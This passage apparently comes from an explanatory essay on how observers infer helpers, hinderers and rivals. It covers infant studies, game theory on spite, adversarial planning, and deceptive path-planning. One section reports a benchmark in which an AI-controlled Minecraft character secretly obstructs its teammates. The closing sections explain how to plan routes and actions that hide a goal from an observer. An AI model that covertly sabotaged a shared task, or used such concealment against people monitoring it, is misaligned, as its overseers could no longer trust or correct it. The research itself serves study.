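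People's judgments sometimes differed from the model's earlier on. In one scenario, Small is about to enter the room with the flower when Large comes up from behind, pushes it one step forward and walks away to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. In the model it was not strong evidence, because Small was nearly there anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also admit that the helpers in their model act only if the other agent has some chance of a worthwhile reward, although people often help with goals they think are very unlikely to succeed. They suggest that a helper's reward might depend on both the other agent's immediate reward and its long-term prospects.

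Some behavior in the maze also fits more than one goal. In one scenario Large passes over both the flower and the tree, so it might want either object or might have a goal that concerns Small. When it steps off the object and blocks Small's path, both the participants and the model infer that it is hindering. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the same ambiguity in cartoons that use this maze, about a robot and a walking cube of cheese. When a hindering robot simply followed its best plan, it went to a green tile and blocked the cheese, and a viewer couldn't tell whether the robot meant to hinder or wanted the tile for itself.

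Chandra and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches for the actions that would make an observer who uses inverse planning most confident of the intended goal. In the new cartoon, the robot pushes the cheese into a corner and blocks the way to the green tile without standing on it. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times as likely to correctly identify the characters' relationship from cartoons made this way.

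These observers didn't need the small agent's goal to change, because the large agent could show that it didn't want the tile by passing up a chance to take it. Ana can't show her goal this way while Ben wants {1,2}, because her two possible goal sets are then identical. To tell which goal she has, an onlooker has to see how she acts when Ben wants something else.

### What infants make of helpers

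Developmental psychologists have asked how early people recognise helping. In a 2007 study by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, infants of 6 and 10 months watched a character fail to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and most infants later reached for the puppet that had pushed it up. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association* proposed a simpler explanation, that the infants liked whichever puppet they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, then tested bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber looked toward the top of the hill, and reported that the infants' choices depended on the climber's gaze.

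Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, avoided the problem of visual cues by keeping the helpful and unhelpful actions the same. They define a helper as we do. In their study, 90 ten-month-old infants saw a toy lion repeatedly reach through a wall for one of two toys, a duck or a flower. Doors then blocked both openings. One elephant lifted the door in front of the toy the lion had been choosing, and another lifted the other door. The infants could then reach for either elephant.

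The researchers varied what the lion's choices revealed and whether the elephants had seen them.

| What the infants had seen | Infants who chose the elephant that gave access to the familiar toy |
|---|---|
| The lion chose between two toys while the elephants watched | 24 of 30 |
| The lion chose between two toys while the elephants were away | 14 of 30 |
| The lion took the only toy there while the elephants watched | 14 of 30 |

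The elephants did the same thing in all three cases. But when the elephants had been away, the infants didn't favour the one that gave the lion the toy it preferred, as they should have if they simply liked anyone who did that. This suggests that the infants distinguished deliberate help from a lucky guess. An elephant that doesn't know what the lion wants can't be trying to give it that, just as Ana can't adapt to a change in Ben's goal that she hasn't noticed.

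Since then, some researchers have failed to find even the basic preference for helpers. The largest attempt, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by the ManyBabies consortium, used the hill scenario again and tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories. The analysis included 567 of them, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Of these, 49.34% preferred the helper, almost exactly what we would expect from chance.

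*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combined 181 results from 4,036 children up to 32 months old, and estimated that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or act fairly. Studies with larger samples found smaller effects, so the true figure may be lower. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed puppet plays to 11-month-olds online. The infants looked longer at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. This preference became unreliable when a puppet acted out of character one time in five, and disappeared if it did so at the start.

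The evidence that young infants prefer helpers is therefore mixed. The evidence for the finding about knowledge, which comes from three groups of 30, is weaker still. Even a clear preference for helpers wouldn't show what infants think a helper's goal is. An infant who likes the puppet that pushes the climber uphill might think the puppet wants the climber to succeed, or just that it wants the climber at the top.

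Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, came closer to the test of changing the goal. Infants aged 14 and 15 months (52 in each experiment) saw one character help another push a boulder up a hill while a third hindered the pusher. The pusher then acquired a new goal, to reach a platform behind a wall. Infants looked for an average of 20.9 seconds when the former hinderer moved the wall out of the way, and 17.2 seconds when the former helper did. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so they seem to have expected the helper to support the new goal, although this required a different action in a different place.

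In a second experiment, Pepe and colleagues kept the new goal but gave it to a new character. The looking times were now almost the same, at 19.4 and 19.6 seconds. The infants apparently expected the helper to want one particular character to succeed, not just anyone who needed help. Similarly, Ana might want Ben in particular to get what he wants, or she might want this for whoever is there. An observer can distinguish these two goals by replacing Ben with Carla, but not by changing Ben's goal.

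This null result is less convincing than a positive one, since the new character may have confused the infants. A third experiment, in which the helper could help either the old character or a new one, also found no difference. Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants may have thought the helper could care even more about the newcomer. So in their last experiment, the helper chose character B over A and C over B, and the infants then saw it choose between A and C. Pepe and colleagues conclude from the four experiments that infants use helping to judge whether one character cares about another and how much.

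### Inferring motives from choices about money

Between adults, the question is often how much one person cares about another. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied this with a game in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players, and the other tries to predict the choice. They argue that one choice rarely reveals a single motive. Suppose someone takes 3 for each player instead of 4 for themselves and 1 for the other. They may be generous, or they may dislike inequality. As with Ana, we can distinguish the motives by changing the situation. If we next offer them 3 each, or 3 for themselves and 5 for the other, a generous person should give the other player 5, and someone who dislikes inequality should choose the equal split.

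Stanley and colleagues drew the payments at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 games, and compared accounts of how people learn to predict each other. In the best account, people treat motives as matters of degree and update their estimates by Bayes' rule after each choice. This account outperformed more than 15,000 models that sort people into a fixed number of types. "Helper" and "hinderer" are therefore probably too crude to describe how people see each other, and a number like ρ, which can take any value, is closer. The players' own choices showed that most people give a stranger's payment some positive weight, but give their own about nine times as much.

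This game measures concern for how much money the other player gets, which isn't quite the same as concern for that player's goal. If Ben had taken a vow of poverty, someone who cared about his goal would stop giving him money, but someone who just wanted him to be richer would continue. Games with money can't distinguish these two motives as long as everyone wants more money.

### Testing AI models

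Researchers have built similar tests for AI models. For *SOMI-TOM*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded three AI-controlled characters trying to make things such as boats and chests in Minecraft. In 15 of the 35 tasks, one character, Jane, had secret instructions to delay the other two, for example by talking about irrelevant things. The researchers then asked people and AI models multiple-choice questions with three possible answers.

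| Type of question | People | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|
| About a complete video, seen from outside | 93.3% | 82.9% |
| About who is carrying what, from one character's viewpoint during the task | 90.0% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o got both of the best AI scores when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

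The questions about the videos cover what the team is trying to make, who made the first item and what each character did, but not who is helping or obstructing. Two of the models named the team's goal correctly in all 35 videos, but they could have done so without noticing that Jane was working against it. When asked what another character was carrying, models often relied on what that character had said it would collect, even when later messages showed that it had collected less. This error could make someone like Jane harder to spot, because a covert obstructor depends on others making it.

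A better test would determine whether Jane wants the others to fail or just doesn't want them to make a chest. A single video about a chest couldn't settle this, so the questioner would have to show Jane with the same companions in several tasks and ask what she would do if they began to build a boat.

### What behaviour can't show

Each of these inferences assumes that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without the assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, this behaviour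 is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would turn that reward function into exactly those actions.

For example, suppose Ana keeps steering the world away from whatever Ben wants. Each row of the table explains everything she does.

| What Ana wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Ben to fail | As well as possible |
| Ben to succeed | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
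| To perform exactly these actions | She takes whichever action is most rewarding at once |

More observation can't distinguish a hinderer who plans well from a helper who plans as badly as possible, even if the observer can predict Ana perfectly in every situation. If Ben's goal changes to {1,3}, either would bring about state 2 or state 4. Changing Ben's goal can still show that Ana's behaviour depends on what he wants, but not whether she wants to help or hinder him. Asking her doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone who plans as badly as possible might say the opposite of what would serve her.

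Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit the evidence, would not lead us to the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning a good planner into its opposite, and a reward function into its negative, adds very little to the program, so the hinderer and the hopeless helper are about equally simple. The explanations in the last two rows of the table are close to the simplest possible, since they need little more than a description of what Ana does. A realistic account is longer because it also has to specify her particular biases.

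Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge two weak points in their argument. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. They therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a planner, take little code. Second, they only conjecture that realistic accounts are longer. Even if that conjecture is wrong, simplicity still doesn't distinguish a reward function from its negative.

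One could reply that many apparent mistakes are sensible for someone with limited time and brainpower, and so assume that people plan as well as their limits allow. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that working this out in practice seems extremely difficult, and that it would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. Economists often assume that people's choices reveal their preferences, which is often close enough, but someone who fails to do something they could have done didn't necessarily want to fail.

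Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They point out that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Behaviour alone can't produce this agreement, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn just by observing. A program could likewise start by assuming that a person is roughly rational, then adjust for that person's systematic mistakes.

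The maze model already contains an assumption of this kind, which is that β is positive. If Large had a single choice to make and moving carried no penalty, changing the signs of both ρ and β would leave exp(βQ) the same for every action, so a hinderer with β = 2 and a helper with β = −2 would behave identically. Requiring β to be positive rules out such a helper, which favors the actions that help least, and assumes only that agents choose better actions more often than worse ones.

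Finer judgments need stronger assumptions, which people don't always share. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people change their minds about which choices are rational. In the scenario where Large pushes Small one step toward the flower and walks away, for example, whether the push counts as evidence of helping depends on whether we expect a helper to bother when Small would probably have got there alone.

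## How should a rival be modelled if its goal is to defeat yours?

Suppose Ben wants {1,3} and knows that Ana is his rival. If she hates the road that runs past her house in states 1 and 2, she wants {3,4}, and state 3 would satisfy them both. If she is a hinderer, her goal set is the complement of Ben's, whatever he wants. Here that is {2,4}, so no state would satisfy them both.

This affects what Ben can gain by bargaining. If Ana hates the road, he can offer to give up state 1 in return for her help in reaching state 3. If she is a hinderer and he narrows his goal to {3} as part of the same offer, she will want {1,2,4}, so his concession only gives her another way to beat him, by bringing about state 1.

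If Ben wants {1,2}, however, the two Anas have the same goal set, and neither has any reason to compromise.

### Why a hinderer makes the interaction zero-sum

Suppose each person's payoff is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If Ana is a hinderer and cares about nothing else, including effort, the two payoffs always add up to 1. Subtracting ½ from each payoff makes the total 0 without changing anyone's preferences. The interaction is then a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (Cantwell, 2003) compares this to a poker pot, which one player wins at the other's expense.

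John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to any such game with two players and a finite number of moves, if the players can choose at random. It states that the game has a value v. Ben has a strategy that gives him an average payoff of at least v whatever Ana does, and Ana has one that keeps his average payoff at or below v whatever he does. Ben therefore doesn't need to predict Ana's move to average at least v, and he may do better if she plays badly.

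For example, suppose Ben chooses up or down while Ana chooses left or right, and their choices lead to these end states:

| | Ana goes left | Ana goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ben goes up | 1 | 4 |
| Ben goes down | 2 | 3 |

If Ben wants {1,3}, he and a hinderer are in effect playing matching pennies. Each should therefore choose by tossing a coin, and the value of the game is ½. The next table shows the outcome for each of Ben's goals, assuming he knows which type of Ana he faces.

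| Ben's goal | A hinderer's best play | Ben's chance against her | Best play if Ana hates the road | Ben's chance against her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | right | 0 | right | 0 |
| {1,3} | toss a coin | ½ | right | 1 |
| {4} | left | 0 | right | 1 |

The Ana who hates the road always goes right, since that leads to state 3 or 4. Ben can rely on this and go down if he wants {1,3} or up if he wants {4}. A hinderer plays differently for each of Ben's goals. When his goal changes, the moves still lead to the same end states, but both players' payoffs change, so he has to rebuild the payoff table and solve the game again. Suppose Ben wanted {1,2} and worked out that she would go right, but he now wants {4}. If he goes up because he still expects her to go right, she will go left, which leads to state 1.

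### Rivals with mixed motives

Many rivals want to do well themselves as well as to see someone else do badly. We can represent this with the earlier formula for caring about someone else's utility, using a negative weight:

U_R = own payoff − kU_you,

where U_R is the rival's utility and U_you is yours. Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, call a negative weight on another player's payoff "partial spite". When k is 0, the rival is an ordinary self-interested player. As k grows, the rival behaves more and more like a hinderer.

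Suppose Ben plans to open a café opposite Ana's. He chooses whether to make it large or small, and she then either keeps her prices or cuts them. Ben cares only about his own profit. If he also hated Ana, we would have to solve for both utilities together.

| Ben's café | Ana's prices | Ben's profit | Ana's profit | U_R if k = 0 | U_R if k = 1 | U_R if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Keep | 6 | 4 | 4 | −2 | −56 |
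| Large | Cut | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −18 |
| Small | Keep | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | −24 |
| Small | Cut | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −10 |

If Ben's café is large, cutting prices costs Ana 2 and Ben 4, so she does it if 4k is more than 2, or k is above 0.5. If his café is small, it costs her 6 and him 2, so k has to be above 3. Ana therefore keeps her prices whatever Ben does if k is 0, cuts them only if his café is large if k is 1, and cuts them in either case if k is 10.

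Ben's best choice changes twice as k increases. If k is below 0.5, he should open the large café and earn 6. If Ana is moderately spiteful, with k between 0.5 and 3, he should appease her by opening the small one and earn 3, because the large one would start a price war. If k is above 3, there will be a price war whichever café he opens, so he should open the large one and earn 2 instead of the 1 he would earn from the small one.

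For a self-interested Ana, cutting prices is a *dominated* move, meaning that another move does at least as well whatever Ben does. With k = 10, cutting prices is the better move in both cases. Powers and colleagues prove in general that a dominated move can stop being dominated once players care about each other's payoffs. Their proof uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the players are kind to each other. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from earlier, cooperating is no longer dominated if a prisoner gives the other's payoff more than half the weight of their own.

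### How one player's hatred changes a game

Klumpp and Mialon (2013), in *On Hatred*, use an equivalent formula with a weight λ between 0 and 1. A player who hates has the utility

(1 − λ) × own payoff − λ × the other's payoff.

The two weights satisfy k = λ/(1 − λ), so k = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5 and k = 10 to about 0.91. When λ is 1, the player cares only about harming the other, a case no finite k can represent.

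If Ana hates Ben and Ben cares only about his own payoff, their utilities add up to (1 − λ) times the sum of their material payoffs, such as their profits. At λ = 0.91, this is about a tenth of the material total. At λ = 1 it is exactly zero, so one player's hatred is enough to make any two-player game zero-sum, even if the players would otherwise share interests. Ben's motives haven't changed, but he now has to choose the move with the best worst-case result.

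When hatred is less extreme, the best response depends on the game. Klumpp and Mialon illustrate this with a contest for a prize worth 1. If the two sides put in efforts s and t, the first wins with probability s/(s + t). Suppose each unit of effort costs the stronger side 1 and the weaker side 2. Their formula for the equilibrium gives these results, where a side's material payoff is its chance of winning minus the cost of its effort:

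| Who hates the other side | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort | Stronger side's payoff | Weaker side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Weaker side, λ = 0.25 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.080 |
| Stronger side, λ = 0.25 | 0.264 | 0.099 | 0.463 | 0.074 |

Hatred makes either side put in more effort, but the opponent's response depends on which side hates. If the weaker side hates, the stronger side fights harder too, which Klumpp and Mialon call "stooping down", whereas if the stronger side hates, the weaker side fights less hard, or "turns the other cheek". A little hatred therefore raises the stronger side's own material payoff but lowers the weaker side's when the weaker side is the one that hates. In this example, if the weaker side's λ rises above 0.5, that side puts in more effort than the stronger side, which then starts to reduce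 its effort.

Hatred also makes people harder to deter. Suppose the authorities want to stop Ana from cutting her prices when Ben opens the large café. If k is 1, a fine of 2 is enough to make her indifferent. If k is 10, the fine has to be 38, because she cares so little about her own money. The authorities could instead pay Ben 3.8 whenever she cuts her prices, which would also make her indifferent. As k rises, the necessary fine grows without limit, but the compensation never has to exceed the 4 that Ben loses. Klumpp and Mialon use this reasoning to argue for heavier penalties for hate crimes and for payments to their victims.

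### When caring about relative payoff pays

Ana's spite can make her richer. In the café game, she earns 4 if k is 0. If k is 1, Ben opens the smaller café to avoid a price war, and she earns 6. If k is 10, she earns only 2.

Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, study when this happens in symmetric games, where no player starts with an advantage. Some players care only about their own material payoff, while others also care about their relative payoff, which is their own payoff divided by the average. They ask which players end up with the higher material payoff.

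One of their main examples is a market with two firms that each choose how much to produce. Suppose each unit earns a profit of 12 minus the firms' total output. Ben maximises his own profit. Ana maximises her profit minus k times his, which is a simpler version of caring about relative payoff.

| k | Ben's output | Ana's output | Ben's profit | Ana's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
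| 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 10.15 | 0.85 | 9.37 |

Ana produces more than an ordinary firm would because she wants to lower Ben's profit. The lower price leads him to produce less, which leaves more of the market to her. Koçkesen and colleagues prove that in markets of this kind, with fairly general demand and costs, the firm that cares about relative profit always earns more than the other. But it needn't earn more than it would without the spite. With k = 10, Ana earns eleven times as much as Ben, but much less than the 16 she would earn if she ignored his profit.

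The result also holds when the players' actions are *strategic complements*, meaning that a higher action by one player makes a higher action more worthwhile for the other. Suppose that, of two players, the one who cares about relative payoff is earning less. If she copied the other player's action, both would earn the same. This would raise her relative payoff, and Koçkesen and colleagues show that it would raise her own payoff too. She would therefore switch, so she can't earn less in equilibrium.

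When actions are *strategic substitutes*, as in the market example, a higher action by one player makes a higher action less worthwhile for the other. The result then needs further conditions, including that the original game has no equilibrium in which the players choose different actions. The Hawk-Dove game shows why. Suppose two doves get 10 each, two hawks get 1 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 15 and the dove gets 5. If Ben is certain to play hawk, Ana may still play dove because she prefers 5 to 1, even though she hates earning less than he does. She then earns a third of what he earns. Hehenkamp (2006), in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, later found that the advantage also exists in some games where actions are not consistently complements or substitutes.

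These results suggest that spite could survive because it is profitable. Koçkesen and colleagues consider a population in which everyone plays against everyone else and preferences spread if they lead to higher earnings. In the games where their theorems apply, a population of players who each care only about their own payoff can't drive out a single newcomer who also cares about relative payoff. They also show that a firm's owner can profit by rewarding a manager partly for relative profit. This works only if the other firm knows about the contract, since otherwise that firm has no reason to produce less.

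### Adversaries who can't calculate everything

All of this assumes that the players can work out the equilibrium, which is impossible in games as complicated as chess. Zuckerman, Kraus and colleagues (2007), in *An Adversarial Environment Model for Bounded Rational Agents in Zero-Sum Interactions*, developed a model for agents with limited time and knowledge. An agent is in an adversarial environment if:

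- it intends to achieve its own goal;
- it believes that its goal and its adversaries' goals are in full conflict, so that only one of them can succeed;
- it believes that each adversary intends to achieve its own goal;
- it has some beliefs about each adversary's *profile*, which covers things like weaknesses, abilities, intentions and trustworthiness.

Three of the four conditions concern what one agent believes, so they can hold for one player of a game and not for the other. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a child who is determined to beat a parent at a board game and believes the parent wants to win too, when the parent may only want the child to enjoy the game.

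The conditions require the goals to conflict but don't require any player to want another to fail, so they fit a chess opponent as well as a hinderer. If Ben's goal changes while he faces a hinderer, he has to update his belief about her goal before he can use the model again.

The agent judges moves with an *evaluation function*, which estimates how good each one is. A move that scores above a certain threshold is highly beneficial. Zuckerman and colleagues then propose six rules, which they call axioms:

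1. *Goal achieving*: if a move would win, make it.
2. *Prevention*: block an adversary's highly beneficial move, even if this doesn't advance your own goal.
3. *Suboptimal tactical moves*: accept a move that looks worse now if you expect the replies to lead to a highly beneficial one later.
4. *Profile detection*: if you have no highly beneficial move, consider one that will make the adversary reveal something about itself without helping it much.
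5. *Alliance formation*: if there are several adversaries, consider a temporary alliance with some of them.
6. *Evaluation maximisation*: if no other rule applies, make the move with the highest estimate.

If a two-player game has a perfect evaluation function and both players can reason without limit, these rules lead to a move as good as the one a full minimax search would choose. They are useful when the estimates are wrong or the search has to stop early.

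Zuckerman and colleagues first looked for evidence in 123 games of Connect Four that people played by email. Players take turns to drop discs into a grid, and the first to line up four wins. White moves first and can always win with perfect play, so the researchers studied how Black won 66 of the games. A program that looked three moves ahead calculated how far the score of each of Black's moves fell short of the best available. The average of the three largest shortfalls in a game was 8.7 when Black won and 13.2 when Black lost.

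In 83% of Black's wins, this average was between 4 and 11.5. It was larger in 12% and smaller in 5%. Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that Black does best by sometimes making moves that look poor but not disastrous. In many of the wins, Black dropped a disc into an empty part of the grid, White ignored it, and Black later built a winning line from it. But the percentages cover only Black's wins, so they don't measure its chances of winning. If small shortfalls were also rare in Black's losses, cautious play was simply rare, and the figures don't show that it was a mistake.

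A later experiment provides better evidence for the rules. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein, in *An Empirical Investigation of the Adversarial Activity Model*, added the rules to computer players and left their evaluation functions unchanged. All six of their Connect Four players improved, especially those with middling evaluation functions. They also tested a player of Risk, a board game about conquering the world:

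| Risk experiment | Wins without the rules | Wins with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Standard map, six players drawn at random | 11.79% | 26.84% |
| Randomly generated maps | 9.16% | 21.36% |
| Standard map, five fixed weak opponents | 31.8% | 57.1% |

Six equally good players would each win about 17% of the time, so on the standard map the rules turned a below-average player into a good one. The results don't show how much each rule contributed.

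Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička, in *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, object that defining adversaries as agents with opposite goals is too narrow, because agents often share some goals and are adversaries only for a time or over some issues. They instead call an action adversarial if it greatly reduces everyone's total welfare and gains the agent little or nothing. By this definition, a price war over the large café is adversarial, since it reduces total profits from 10 to 4 and Ana loses money too. But if total welfare includes her pleasure at Ben's failure, the definition can miss a hinderer. In a zero-sum game, for example, no action counts as adversarial because the total never changes.

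### What Ben loses by misjudging Ana

Suppose Ben wants {1,3} in the game with four end states but doesn't know what Ana wants. He can plan for the worst by tossing a coin, or he can assume that she hates the road and go down.

| Ben's plan | His chance if Ana hates the road | His chance if Ana is a hinderer who foresees his plan |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | ½ | ½ |
| Go down | 1 | 0 |

Wrongly treating her as a hinderer halves his chance of success, while wrongly assuming that she hates the road reduces it to zero. Going down is still the better plan if he thinks the probability that she is a hinderer is below ½. In the café game, planning for the worst means opening the large café, which guarantees him 2. The small café would earn him 3 if k is 1, but if he opens it on that assumption and k is really 10, he earns only 1.

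*A Formalization of Equilibria for Multiagent Planning* (Bowling, Jensen and Veloso, 2002) gives an example from a simplified game of soccer. Player A has the ball, and player B stands between A and the goal. A can score through a northern or a southern square, but loses the ball by running into B.

- If B is a teammate, A should wait for B to step aside and then go straight for the goal. This is certain to work.
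- If B wants A to score, but only through the southern square, A should go south and then west. This is also certain to work.
- If B wants A to fail, A should move about unpredictably until the way is clear and then try to score. This may work, but A can't guarantee it.

Suppose B prefers the southern square. If A mistakes B for an ordinary teammate, each waits for the other and neither ever scores. If A mistakes B for a hinderer, A will probably score eventually, because B stands still, but A gives up a plan that was certain to work within a few moves.

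Military planners face the same choice. Haywood wrote in *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954) that American doctrine told commanders to choose the most promising course of action given what the enemy could do. He compared this doctrine, which he called conservative, to von Neumann's theory, and proposed using game theory to analyse the risk of departing from the doctrine.

Klumpp and Mialon argue that this approach suits zero-sum conflicts but didn't suit the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid nuclear war, so whether they would use their weapons mattered more than how many they had. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American government described its enemies as motivated by hatred and difficult to deter, and adopted a policy of striking first if necessary. Klumpp and Mialon consider this policy logical if the opponents really are motivated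 by pure hatred. But planning for the worst requires an accurate estimate of what the enemy can do. The United States applied the policy to Iraq and then did not find the weapons of mass destruction it had expected.

Worst-case planning also ignores a rival's weaknesses, which is a drawback even when the rival does want you to fail. Zuckerman and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Shaul Markovitch and Ronit Reger in which a Connect Four program won 55.6% of its games before it learned its opponent's weaknesses and 69% afterwards. It won more by sometimes choosing moves that would have been worse against a perfect player, which is risky if the opponent has improved.

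Treating someone as a hinderer may make them one. Klumpp and Mialon point out that people often come to hate those who attack them, though their model leaves this out. If Ana hates only the road and Ben attacks her, she may start to want him to fail, and state 3 would then no longer satisfy them both.

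## Can an agent protect itself by hiding or changing its goal?

If Ana is a hinderer, her aim depends on what she believes Ben wants. Ben can therefore defend himself by hiding his goal or changing it, though neither would work if she just hated the road.

Secrecy can also help against a rival with a fixed goal. A chess player who disguises a plan makes their moves harder to predict, but does not change what the rival wants.

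### What hiding a goal can achieve

If Ana can bring about any of the four end states and knows Ben's goal, she always succeeds, whether she is a helper or a hinderer. If she thinks Ben's goal is equally likely to be {1,2}, {1,3} or {4}, her best choice as a helper is state 1, because it satisfies two of the three goals. As a hinderer, she does best by choosing any other state, because each satisfies only one.

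| | Ben's chance if Ana knows his goal | Ben's average chance if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is a helper | 1 | ⅔ |
| Ana is a hinderer | 0 | ⅓ |

Secrecy adds ⅓ to Ben's chance of success against a hinderer and subtracts ⅓ with a helper. If he can't tell which she is, he should hide his goal only if he thinks she is more likely to be a hinderer. Even with perfect secrecy, his chance is poor against a hinderer who controls the outcome, because most end states don't satisfy most of the goals he might have.

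### Routes that keep several destinations plausible

Ben usually has to act on his goal, and his actions may reveal it. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) studies this problem for someone crossing a map. In its example, a convoy is taking a VIP to one of five places, and an observer will send an assassin as soon as she works out which one.

The observer compares how far the convoy is from each destination now with how far away it was at the start:

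cost difference = distance from here − distance from the start.

She considers a destination more probable when its difference is lower. Suppose the convoy started 10 km from both the airport and the harbour, and is now 4 km from the airport and 7 km from the harbour. The differences are −6 and −3, so she favours the airport. Her estimate depends only on where the convoy is, so a planner can calculate it in advance for every point on the map.

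A point on the route is deceptive if, when the planner reaches it, the real destination doesn't look like the single most probable one to an observer. The planner can achieve this by making a false destination look more likely, or by leaving the observer unsure. Masters and Sardina mention an experiment with robot squirrels that visited empty food stores when they thought a competitor was watching, and kept their food longer as a result. In another experiment, drones hid the route they were scouting by flying over every road that could carry military traffic.

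When one false destination looks likeliest, the size of the deception is the gap between its probability and that of the real one. For the observer's uncertainty, researchers use Shannon's entropy, which *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) gives as

−Σ P(g) log₂ P(g),

where P(g) is the probability she gives to destination g. It is 0 if she is certain, and about 1.58 if she thinks three destinations are equally likely.

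Masters and Sardina concentrate on how close the convoy can get before the truth becomes obvious. They call the final deceptive point on a route its *last deceptive point*. Let a be the distance from the start to the real destination, b the distance from the start to a false one, and c the distance between the two. The observer finds the two equally probable at a point on the way between them whose distance from the real destination is

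β = (c + a − b)/2.

If a and b are both 10 km and c is 8 km, then β is 4 km. If the false destination is 14 km from the start instead of 10, β is 2 km. If it is 18 km from the start, the shortest route to it passes through the real destination, so β is 0 and the convoy reveals nothing until it stops. When there are several false destinations, the one with the smallest β sets the limit. How long the convoy can hide its destination depends heavily on where else it might plausibly be going.

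Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on 50 problems made from video-game maps, each with three false destinations. The last two columns of the table show how many routes were deceptive at 50% and 99% of the way to the point where concealment becomes impossible.

| Route | Average length | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To a false destination first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
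| Directly through the best last deceptive point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Through the same point, avoiding revealing places | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Visiting a false destination made the journey 74% longer. The last strategy was just as deceptive and made the journey only 15% longer, but computing its route took thousands of times as long as computing the shortest one. Masters and Sardina expect that calculating the probabilities in advance would remove most of that delay.

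These results assume that the observer doesn't expect deception. If the convoy drives through a false destination without stopping, a person will realise at once that it was going somewhere else, but the observer in the model continues to favour the false destination for some time. An observer who meets the same traveller repeatedly could also learn the traveller's habits. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) addresses this problem. According to *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), most optimisation-based methods still plan a single route for one agent in surroundings that don't change.

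### Plans for enemies and plans for friends

A stronger method would work even if the observer knew about it. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) develops one for observers who see only part of what happens. In its example, informants at a port can report that someone loaded a crate onto a ship, but not which crate. The observer can identify the crate from what remained in stock if the port loads it before taking delivery of more cargo, but not if the delivery comes first. Both plans are equally efficient, so the port can choose based on whether it wants her to know.

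The planner hides a goal by finding a plan that the observer can't distinguish from plans for at least k different goals. It takes the real goal and k − 1 decoys, chooses one of the k at random, and works out a sequence of reports that fits all of them. It then looks for a plan that achieves the real goal and produces exactly those reports. Because the choice was random, an observer who runs the same program learns nothing more and can identify the real goal with a probability of at most 1/k.

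That limit assumes that Ana had no earlier reason to think one of the k goals more likely than the others. If she already thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben wants {1,2}, reports that fit all three of his candidate goals equally well leave her at 50%. The planner must also know exactly what the observer can see, and the observer receives the reports only after the plan is complete.

A helper needs the other agent to follow the opposite kind of plan, one that fits at most j goals. The same program can find such plans with a small change. If Ana is a helper and Ben's actions rule out everything except {1,2}, she can bring about state 1 or 2 without asking him. Kulkarni and colleagues tested both versions on three standard sets of planning problems with five possible goals. Plans that left at least three goals possible were 21% to 28% longer than the shortest plans, and plans that left at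 most two possible were longer by a similar amount, 15% to 29%.

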